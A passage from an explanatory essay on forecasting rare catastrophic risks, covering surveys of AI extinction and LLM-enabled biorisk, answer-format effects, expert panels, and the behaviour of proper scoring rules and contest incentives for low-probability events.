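1. The 0.1% total includes 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% from the case where the event happens. The other 0.05% belongs to the case where it doesn't, so P(U|not c) is about 0.05%.
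2. Moving from 0.1% to 10% gives a KL of 0.367. Moving from 0.1% to 0.05% gives 0.00015.
3. The value of information is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. Learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction would be worth −0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999 = 0.00791. The event therefore supplies 25% of the most this person could learn.

By comparison, an event that has a 40% chance of happening but would raise the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.15% supplies about 1%. An unlikely event can be worth asking about if it would change the forecaster's estimate a lot.

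McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom answered some of the shortlisted questions. The table compares average answers to three of those questions. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.25% and the experts gave it 17%. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match people across a wide range of subjects.

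| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Change in extinction risk if it happens | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | ×13 | 3.6% |
| | Experts | 37% | ×1.9 | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | Superforecasters | 38% | ×2.4 | 1.6% |
| | Experts | 54% | ×1.4 | 3.0% |
| No AGI that passes tests of safe behaviour by 2070 | Superforecasters | 34% | ×0.8 | 0.4% |
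| | Experts | 46% | ×1.5 | 14.7% |

Most of the 3.6% in the first row comes from the superforecaster in the worked example, who raised the risk a hundredfold while the other seven averaged no change. Without that person, the share of maximum information would fall to about 0.5%. The last event moved the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody would have built AGI, which would make extinction less likely. A question writer could avoid this ambiguity by asking first whether AGI exists and then whether it behaves safely.

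The interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites, judging by the superforecasters' answers. This is good evidence that interviewing experts beats choosing questions by popularity, though it comes from only eight people. The measure also relies on forecasters predicting their own reactions. Someone who expects to move from 0.1% to 10% after a frightening event might move only to 0.2% when it happens, and researchers can't start checking this until the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The public can now forecast the extinction question and four of the warning events in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series.

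### Conditional forecasts of an engineered epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to study a much nearer risk. Its summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for various capabilities that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, might have by early 2026.

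The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. This rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

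Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

The experts' estimate has not necessarily risen to 1.5%. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% after an event can give that event at most a 20% chance, by the same reasoning that caught A's contradiction. So the 0.3% fits people who thought the result unlikely to come so soon, and anyone who learned of it should have moved towards the higher number. (These are medians, so they may not describe any one expert's views exactly.) But an expert who had given 1.5% while imagining a model that was also useful at the laboratory bench might decide, on seeing o3, that the test was easier to pass than she had thought and less relevant to the danger. The surprise shows that experts were wrong about the pace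 of AI progress, but not whether they were right that the risk would rise fivefold.

The company Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 to measure how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. They also said that if a future trial found that models improved performance fivefold, the probability of an outbreak would double. Conditional questions like this are useful because someone can run the trial again and see whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

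### How the answer format changes the answer

The XPT's organisers put some of the tournament's questions to a separate group of college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Asking them for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, according to a reader who quoted the result in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. That shift would turn an estimate of 1% into one in a hundred million, and it is far larger than the factor of 200 between A and B.

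The same reader suggested that this happens because people usually see percentages for fairly likely events, such as a candidate winning an election, and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one survey and 1 in 10 million in another. If so, we can't learn much from either number, because the person may have no belief more precise than the phrase.

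Another participant suspected that examples of very rare events had lowered the answers more than the odds format had. He suggested testing this by reversing the pairing. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare examples, such as the roughly 0.0003% lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Lower estimates from the first group would suggest that the examples had the stronger effect.

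The graduates' other answers suggest that many of them had not thought hard about the numbers. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500 and their median estimate of the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years. The two medians may come from different people, but they are hard to reconcile.

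One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and the format had less room to influence them, and because superforecasters should be more comfortable converting between odds and percentages. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't show how small the effect would be. As the first reader replied, a shift of three orders of magnitude among superforecasters would be much smaller than the public's and would still transform the results. A simple, direct test would be to randomly assign experts to one format or the other.

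The period a question covers can also make the same risk look large or small. If the danger stayed constant each year, B's 20% by 2100 would be about 0.3% a year, which sounds much less alarming, and A's 0.1% would be about 1 in 75,000 a year. An organiser could ask forecasters for both the annual and the cumulative probability and have them reconcile the two before submitting.

### Making small numbers easier to give

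Asking for "1 in N" lets people express very small probabilities without counting zeros. It does nothing to prevent the effect seen in the public survey, and it makes careless averaging riskier. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, the average of their probabilities is about 5%, or 1 in 20, but averaging the two Ns gives 1 in 505.

A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same space. On an ordinary 20-centimetre slider from 0% to 100%, the gap between 0.01% and 0.1% is less than a fifth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic slider of the same length that runs from one in a million to certainty, it is over three centimetres. But the designer has to choose where the scale starts, and that choice changes the answers of people who aim for the middle when they are unsure. The middle of this slider is 1 in 1,000. If it started at one in a billion, the middle would be about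 1 in 32,000.

Comparisons with familiar events can make small probabilities easier to understand. A's 0.1% is close to the chance of getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin (1 in 1,024), and B's 20% is slightly more than the chance of rolling a five on a die. The organiser can ask A whether a catastrophe by 2100 seems more or less likely than ten heads in a row, then repeat the question with seven or thirteen heads. This resembles the equivalent-bet exercise used in calibration courses, except that most of the chances are far smaller. The examples should span the whole range of probabilities, because a list of only very unlikely events, such as lottery wins and lightning strikes, could lower everyone's answers.

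Forecasters can also split a risk into steps with less extreme probabilities. The report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple model that combines historical cases with expert judgment. One input is the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. If AI raised that share by 10 percentage points, and a study of the other parts of an attack also showed a significant effect, the model's annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. A reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much the overall probability changes.

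Small errors in the probabilities of the steps can multiply, though. Suppose an analyst thinks a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with a 25% chance once the previous ones have occurred. The product is about 0.1%. If each chance is really 50%, the product is about 3%, which is 32 times as high. She may also have overlooked other routes to the catastrophe. Adding steps to a story tends to lower the product, while adding routes tends to raise the total, so two analysts can get very different answers by dividing the problem differently.

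The evidence that splitting a question helps comes mainly from ordinary questions. When Bosse and colleagues had AI forecasters work through subquestions first, their Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But about 30% of the events in the full question set happened, so the result is only weak evidence about whether splitting helps with chances of one in a thousand.

McCaslin and colleagues' follow-up survey shows how splitting can change a very small estimate. They gave their superforecasters 16 scenarios, one for every combination of four warning events. Each person estimated the probability of every scenario and the risk of extinction within it, then saw the overall risk that these answers implied. The seven participants' average estimate of extinction from AI was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people were responsible for the increase, one moving from 0.1% to 0.4%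 and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have noticed dangers they had missed before as they thought through the scenarios, but the second survey came at least seven months after the first, so news about AI may have changed their minds instead.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute described the forecasting of low probabilities as "very little studied" and mentioned a project to change that. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which announced its study of engineered epidemics, listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. Until results are available, an organiser can at least ask for the same probability in two formats. If a forecaster answers 0.1% on one page and 1 in 5 million on another, the organiser shouldn't take her 0.1% literally.

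### Letting experts give a range

Many experts would say that their evidence doesn't support a single number, and they might prefer to answer "between 0.01% and 1%". This is a different kind of range from the 90% intervals in calibration courses. A trainer can check whether an interval for the year of Shakespeare's birth contains 1564, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that its probability was between 0.01% and 1%.

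Such ranges are also hard to reward. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study forecasters with imprecise beliefs, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They require an honest report to do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the set. They prove that only a rule that gives every report the same score meets this condition, which leaves forecasters no reason to be honest.

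Suppose an expert believes that the chance of an outbreak is between 0.1% and 10%, and she is deciding whether to report 1% or 5% under the Brier score. Reporting 1% has the better expected score if the chance is 0.1%, but reporting 5% does if the chance is 10%. She can't say which report is better without deciding how to weigh the possibilities, and she gave a range to express her uncertainty about how to weigh them.

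Singh and colleagues' solution involves whoever will use the forecast. Suppose a health ministry will set its vaccine budget based on the expert's range and pay her a share of the benefit. If the ministry announces that it will use the midpoint, she knows that "between 1% and 9%" and "exactly 5%" will lead to the same budget and the same pay, so she has no reason to reveal her range.

The ministry can avoid this by choosing the rule at random after she reports. It might pick a point near the bottom of her range, near the top or anywhere between, and it tells her beforehand how likely each choice is. If she exaggerates the upper end, the ministry will overspend whenever it picks a point near the top, and her share will shrink. Singh and colleagues prove that, with suitable probabilities, she does strictly best by reporting her true range.

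The proof assumes that the expert judges her own prospects by whatever rule the ministry draws. It also requires a decision that can respond to small changes in probability, such as setting a budget. A ministry that could only approve or ban a technology would make the same choice for many different ranges, so it couldn't reward the expert for distinguishing between them. Like other scoring rules, this one rewards the expert only when someone can observe the outcome.

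For most surveys, asking for a range and a best guess without tying payment to the range is more practical. If A says "0.01% to 1%, probably 0.1%", readers learn that she would not be very surprised by an estimate ten times her best guess, but not whether she and B would mean the same thing by a wide range.

### Delphi and IDEA panels

The organiser of a panel also has to decide when its members may talk to each other. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser summarises their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates, often over several rounds. McCaslin and colleagues mention Delphi as a related method that may be useful for forecasting research.

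The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds open discussion. It suits risk models that are split into steps, because a panel can work through the inputs one at a time.

Suppose four specialists have to estimate the chance that a terrorist group with access to a language model makes a working virus within a year.

1. **Investigate.** Each specialist studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes should keep people from settling on a number too early. Their best guesses are 1%, 2%, 3% and 40%.
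2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and asks what could explain the differences. It emerges that the fourth specialist had assumed a group with a trained virologist, while the others had imagined amateurs. The panel agrees to consider amateurs only.
3. **Estimate.** Each specialist privately gives a new set of numbers. The best guesses are now 1%, 3%, 4% and 8%.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser averages them to get 4%. Nobody has to pretend to agree with that figure.

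Without the discussion, the average would have been 11.5%, and most of that would have come from a misunderstanding. The panel found a flaw in the question that its writer had missed. In a real risk model, the organiser would write a separate question for groups with a trained virologist, so that the model still covered that risk.

The XPT followed a similar sequence. According to Williams, participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams to discuss them and produce a team forecast. Each team also wrote down the best argument for its median, the reasons for higher and lower forecasts, and its members' remaining disagreements.

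People's private estimates before and after a discussion show how much their forecasts changed, but it is harder to establish why. In the study that followed Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the range of forecasts of an outbreak became notably narrower after participants had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The new evidence may have persuaded them, or some may have moved towards the group. An organiser could separate these effects by showing half the participants only the results.

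## Choosing a scoring rule for rare and severe events

The Brier score and the log score both reward honesty, but a forecaster who says 1% when she believes 0.1% expects to lose far more under the log score. Even a well-chosen rule can reward dishonest forecasts if people look only at the disasters that happened, or if the organiser gives a prize to whoever scores best.

### Why honesty pays under both rules

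Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and she reports q. She expects a Brier score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying this out gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Her report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper, and misreporting increases her expected penalty by (p − q)².

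Under the log score, she expects −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting what she would expect from an honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that McCaslin and colleagues used to rank questions. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Then

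p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0

The left side is minus the cost, so the cost is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if q = p.

Infinitely many other rules are proper, and they all have the same structure. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, set it out for penalties. Let L(p) be the penalty that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the Brier score this is p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at 50%. Every proper rule has an L that is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and every concave function gives a proper rule. If L is smooth and L′ is its slope, the penalties for reporting q are

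- L(q) + (1 − q)L′(q) if the event happens
- L(q) − qL′(q) if it does not.

A forecaster who believes p and reports q therefore expects a penalty of L(q) + (p − q)L′(q). On a graph, this is the height at p of the tangent to L at q. Because L is concave, the tangent never passes below it, so she can't expect a lower penalty than L(p), the penalty she expects if she reports p. Witkowski and colleagues state the result for rewards instead of penalties, which reverses the sign, so in their version every proper rule comes from a convex function.

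How heavily a scoring rule penalizes an error depends on the curvature of its expected score, plotted against the true probability for an accurate forecast. For small errors, the expected penalty is about half the curvature times (p − q)², where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. The Brier score's curvature is 2 everywhere. The log score's is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% but about 1,000 at 0.1%.

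### A tenfold error near zero

The table gives the average cost of several misreports.

| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.040 | 0.88 |

Under the Brier score, exaggerating a risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, adds the same expected penalty as reporting 50.9% instead of 50%, because both reports are off by 0.9 percentage points. The log score also depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it penalizes the tenfold exaggeration about 40 times as much as the smaller one. An expert who believes 20% and reports 0.1% expects to lose about four times as much under the log score as one who believes 0.1% and reports 20%, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally.

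Under either rule, forecasters have little reason to be careful once the probabilities are small enough. For a forecaster who believes a small probability p, reporting 10p instead increases the expected penalty by about 81p² under the Brier score and 6.7p under the log score. Each tenfold drop in p reduces the Brier increase by a factor of 100 and the log increase by a factor of 10.

An organiser can multiply all the scores by a large sum of money, and the rule stays proper. Suppose a sponsor wants a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% to lose $100 on average by reporting 1%. The sponsor would have to charge about $1.23 million per point under a Brier contract, or about $14,800 under a log contract. If the catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had honestly reported 0.1% would owe $1.23 million under the Brier contract and about $103,000 under the log contract.

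However, the Brier contract can never cost more than $1.23 million, while the log contract has no upper limit. Someone who had reported one in a billion would owe about $308,000, and someone who had reported zero would owe an infinite amount. The sponsor could cap the debt by treating every report below 0.01% as 0.01%, but the rule would then be proper but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believed the probability was one in a million would get the same score for any report from zero to 0.01%, so she would have no incentive to report one in a million rather than another number in that range.

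A forecaster can also have a good average Brier score while making errors that are very costly for the people using the forecasts. Suppose a health agency receives forecasts of 10,000 possible outbreaks, and 100 of them happen. One forecaster gives 100% to 50 of those and 0% to everything else, for an average Brier score of 0.005. Another gives 1% every time and gets a worse score, 0.0099. The agency can spend $1 million to prevent an outbreak that would do $1 billion of damage, so it acts whenever the probability is above 0.1%. If it follows the first forecaster, it spends $50 million on precautions and suffers $50 billion of damage, whereas if it follows the second, it spends $10 billion and suffers no outbreaks.

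Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, doing well on one scoring rule, such as Brier's, does not guarantee that every user will do about as well as they would have with a constant forecast of the overall rate. Good calibration does guarantee this in the long run. In the example, the first forecaster called some events impossible, and 0.5% of them happened. If she had said 0.5%, the agency would have taken precautions against all of them. Her infinite log score would have revealed the problem.

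### What an uneventful century would show

Another advantage of the log score for judging forecasters is that the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, A's log score will be better than B's by 0.222, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^0.222, or the 1.25 calculated earlier. It would take 14 independent periods like this one, all without a catastrophe, to favour A by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour B by 0.2/0.001, or 200 to 1.

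The evidence builds up even more slowly when both probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of independent events and another gives 0.1%. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 therefore takes ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 331, events if none of them happens.

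A forecaster who is right to say 0.1% still has a 28% chance of seeing at least one event in 331 questions. One event would multiply the odds favoring a forecast of 1% over hers by 10, and she would need about 254 more questions without an event to offset it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 0.01% over 0.1% takes about 3,300 questions with no events.

A better scoring rule would not make these records much shorter. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that when choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects the truth more often than one based on the likelihood ratio. The log score already uses that ratio. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that rare events can require large samples even when suitable scores exist.

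### The forecaster's dilemma

People often ask how good a forecast was only after a disaster, so forecasts that play down a risk get less scrutiny when nothing happens. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had already been reduced to two years.

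If people judge forecasts only when disaster strikes, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who expects to receive a Brier score only if the catastrophe happens has an expected penalty of p(1 − q)², where p is the probability she believes and q is the probability she reports. She minimises this penalty by reporting 100%, whatever she believes.

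They showed the problem with 10,000 simulated observations of a quantity that was partly predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. A second always forecast the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives average squared errors for their best guesses and log scores for their full probability distributions, and lower is better for both.

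| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall but the best score in the extreme cases. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict, because even the perfect forecaster then has little warning of an extreme result. When enough of the outcome is predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best in the extreme cases too.

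Economic forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best over the whole period looked poor when they scored only the most extreme tenth of the quarters. In those quarters, all four models also seemed, implausibly, to predict inflation a year ahead better than current inflation.

Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose an organiser multiplies the score by 100 if a catastrophe happens and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is p does best by reporting 100p/(100p + 1 − p). A, who believes 0.1%, should therefore report 9%, and B, who believes 20%, should report 96%. A reader who knew the weights could recover their real beliefs, but one who took the published numbers literally would be badly misled.

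The dilemma also affects how people should judge B if a catastrophe happens. The ratio of 200 to 1 in his favour is sound if someone chose beforehand to compare him with A. But suppose 50 experts each gave 20% to a different, unrelated catastrophe, critics gave each one 0.1%, and only one happened. Journalists will naturally interview the expert who warned about it. Yet the whole record favours the critics by about 270 to 1, because 200 × (0.8/0.999)⁴⁹ is about 0.004.

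Collecting all the disasters and asking who gave them the highest probability makes even calibrated forecasters look complacent. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. The manager asks why the demand forecast was so low, but nobody checks the forecast on ordinary days. An evaluator can avoid this problem by grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome, for example by collecting all the occasions on which someone said 20% and counting how many of the events followed.

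### Weighting severe outcomes without spoiling the rule

An organiser can give severe outcomes more weight and keep the rule proper, provided that the weights don't depend on what happens. Suppose forecasters give the probabilities that a pandemic in the next decade will kill more than 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people. The organiser can give the three Brier scores weights of 1, 10 and 100. Each question keeps its weight whether the answer is yes or no, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

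The continuous version, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, adds up weighted Brier scores for every possible threshold. When Lerch and colleagues used it to score their simulated forecasters on the highest outcomes, the extremist came last again, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution, without any knowledge of the particular case, scored 0.019, so the rule hardly distinguished this forecaster from the perfect one.

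Weighting can't make up for missing events. If no pandemic in the next decade kills more than a million people, whoever gave the lowest probabilities will get the best score on all three questions, whatever the weights. In another of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, meaning that very large values were unusually likely. They then compared a thin-tailed forecast with one closer to the truth. As they raised the threshold above which outcomes counted, the weighted scores picked out the better forecast less and less often, and two of the three increasingly favoured the thin-tailed one.

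Proper scoring rules cannot assess some properties of extremes, even with unlimited data. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) examines properties such as the largest possible outcome and how quickly the probabilities of ever larger outcomes shrink. Suppose Carla gives a full forecast of the death toll from the next pandemic and rules out anything above 100 million. Dev copies her forecast but mixes in a one-in-a-million chance of a model in which the toll could reach 8 billion. His worst case is 80 times hers, but if Carla is right, his expected log score is worse than hers by at most about one millionth.

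The same trick works against any proper rule whose expected scores are finite. If Dev gives the second model a share λ, propriety limits his extra expected penalty to λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. He can make this as small as he likes by shrinking λ, but his worst case stays at 8 billion until λ reaches zero. Brehmer and Strokorb use this kind of jump to prove that no scoring rule can make the true worst case the unique best answer.

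Asking for other quantities and calculating the worst case from them doesn't help either. Under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved quantities is enough to calculate the tail properties. This approach does work for the variance, a measure of spread. No rule can elicit the variance directly, but it can be calculated from the average and the average of the squared values.

The result does not apply to the question that A and B answered, "Will at least 10% of humanity die?" That question has a fixed threshold, and the Brier and log scores are strictly proper for it. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical decisions usually also depend on less extreme features of the distribution, such as the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded. An organiser should therefore ask about specific death tolls, and shouldn't expect any payment scheme to test an expert's opinion of the worst possible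 pandemic.

### Prizes and platform rules

A single prize can lead forecasters to understate their fears as well as exaggerate them. If A and B compete on the catastrophe question alone, A might report 0.1% while B believes the probability is 20%. An honest report from B would win only if the catastrophe happened, so he thinks it gives him a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 0% would beat A whenever there was no catastrophe, so he thinks it gives him an 80% chance. If he reports 0% for that reason, the organiser never learns that he was worried.

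The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues propose would remove his reason to lie. A's chance of winning is 50% plus half the amount by which B's Brier score exceeds hers. This chance is linear in her own score, so the better she expects to score, the more likely she is to win. But the result would be only weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. A would win with a probability of only 52% if the century passed without a catastrophe, and B would win with a probability of 68% if one happened. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts from two people on one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

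A contest with many questions can do better. One proposal is to hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. With this method, forecasters have reason to be honest only if they believe the events are unrelated, which is doubtful for a set of catastrophes.

Many organisers keep the ordinary contest and hope that a large number of questions will make people honest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that the best forecaster can still gain by misreporting. In their example, she knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. Her rivals always get a Brier score of 0.25. If she is honest, she scores 0.01 when the more likely outcome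 happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, so she wins if fewer than 30% of the outcomes surprise her. If she reports 30% and 70% instead, she scores 0.09 or 0.49 and wins if fewer than 40% surprise her. This makes her average score worse but makes her more likely to win.

In contests of 32 such events, an honest expert would lose to rivals who always forecast 50% less than once in a thousand times, so she has little to gain by hedging. If she did hedge, the organiser would have more to lose, because each of her forecasts would be wrong by 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if neither expects to be far ahead and each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about what the other will report.

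Forecasters have more incentive to distort their forecasts when there are few questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions under Metaculus' scoring rule. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two forecasts. The benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller once there were more than about ten questions.

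Sempere and Lawsen also found a rule that was improper without any prize. Good Judgment Open and some other sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's life for which she had a forecast. The trouble came from questions that could close early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question will resolve as "no" after a year. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

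0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

This is lowest when q is 74%, although she believes the probability is 10%. The rule gives an early "yes" 26 times the weight of a "no" over the same two weeks, so it rewards overstating the risk, just as putting extra weight on disasters does. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that a two-year question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, would have been a severe case of this flaw.

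An organiser can correct the rule by fixing the weight of each day in advance. The first two weeks would then count for 2/52 of the score even if the event happened, and the best report would be 10%. Sempere and Lawsen described the rules as of 2021. Sites can change their formulas, so anyone using a forecaster's record should check which rule produced it.

Even a proper scoring rule can produce misleading averages if forecasters choose their own questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. She can improve her average by answering many questions about unlikely disasters, so a good average may reflect easy questions rather than skill.

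### Accuracy and the size of the loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, objects to yes-or-no forecasts themselves. In his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a trader says the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. The two positions are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because it will then lose 2.3% on average. A score for predicting the direction would reward the trader for saying "up", but his employer would lose money on average by betting on a rise.

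Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a good record on yes-or-no questions need not lead to good results in practice, and can even be a sign of bad ones. He says the difference between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs may be marginal when outcomes follow a bell curve, but can be very large under fat tails, where a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

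Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to a pandemic that kills more than a million people. They will get identical Brier scores whatever happens, even if one thinks such a pandemic would kill 2 million people on average and the other 11 million. (Both averages are possible under a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a toll falls as a fixed power of the toll, 2 for the first forecaster and 1.1 for the second.) The first therefore expects 20,000 deaths from this risk and the second 110,000, a difference that should matter a great deal to a health ministry.

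Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, replied to this criticism in 2022 with his colleagues Lu and Mellers. They argued that Taleb was attacking a claim they had never made. Their tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' probability judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly, not to estimate the tails of distributions. They regarded the two approaches as complementary, since Taleb's priority is to warn of systemic risks even if that means many false alarms. They also asked how anyone could justify accepting so many false alarms without judging, at least tacitly, how likely the disasters were. But they conceded that it was unclear how much their methods could improve judgments about rare, high-impact events.

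A threshold of 10% of humanity already limits how much the size of the loss can vary, because the worst possible death toll is only ten times larger. Taleb's objection that yes-or-no forecasts ignore the size of the loss is much stronger against a question about 100,000 deaths, where the toll could be tens of thousands of times the threshold. The objection also applies to the 10% question if someone thinks extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone, which is a reason to ask about extinction separately, as the XPT did.

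A decision still requires a probability even when the size of the loss is known. With 800 million deaths at stake, A's 0.1% implies 800,000 expected deaths and B's 20% implies 160 million. Both would support a precaution that reliably prevented the catastrophe and did little harm. If the precaution caused 10 million deaths through lost growth and delayed medicines, B would still support it and A would not, and they would again be arguing about whose probability was right.

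## What happens to scores when an event may never be resolved

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster expects to be scored whatever happens. Expert B has reason to doubt this, because the institute that promised to score his 20% forecast might not survive the catastrophe. If he expects to be scored mainly if the catastrophe doesn't happen, he can improve his expected score by reporting less than 20%.

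### The best report when scoring is uncertain

Let r₁ be the chance that the organiser scores the forecast if the event happens, and r₀ the chance if it doesn't. The forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports q. Her penalty is S₁(q) if the event happens and S₀(q) if it doesn't, and she pays nothing if nobody scores her. Her expected penalty is therefore

p·r₁·S₁(q) + (1 − p)·r₀·S₀(q)

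Dividing this by p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, which doesn't depend on her report, gives

p\*·S₁(q) + (1 − p\*)·S₀(q), where p\* = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

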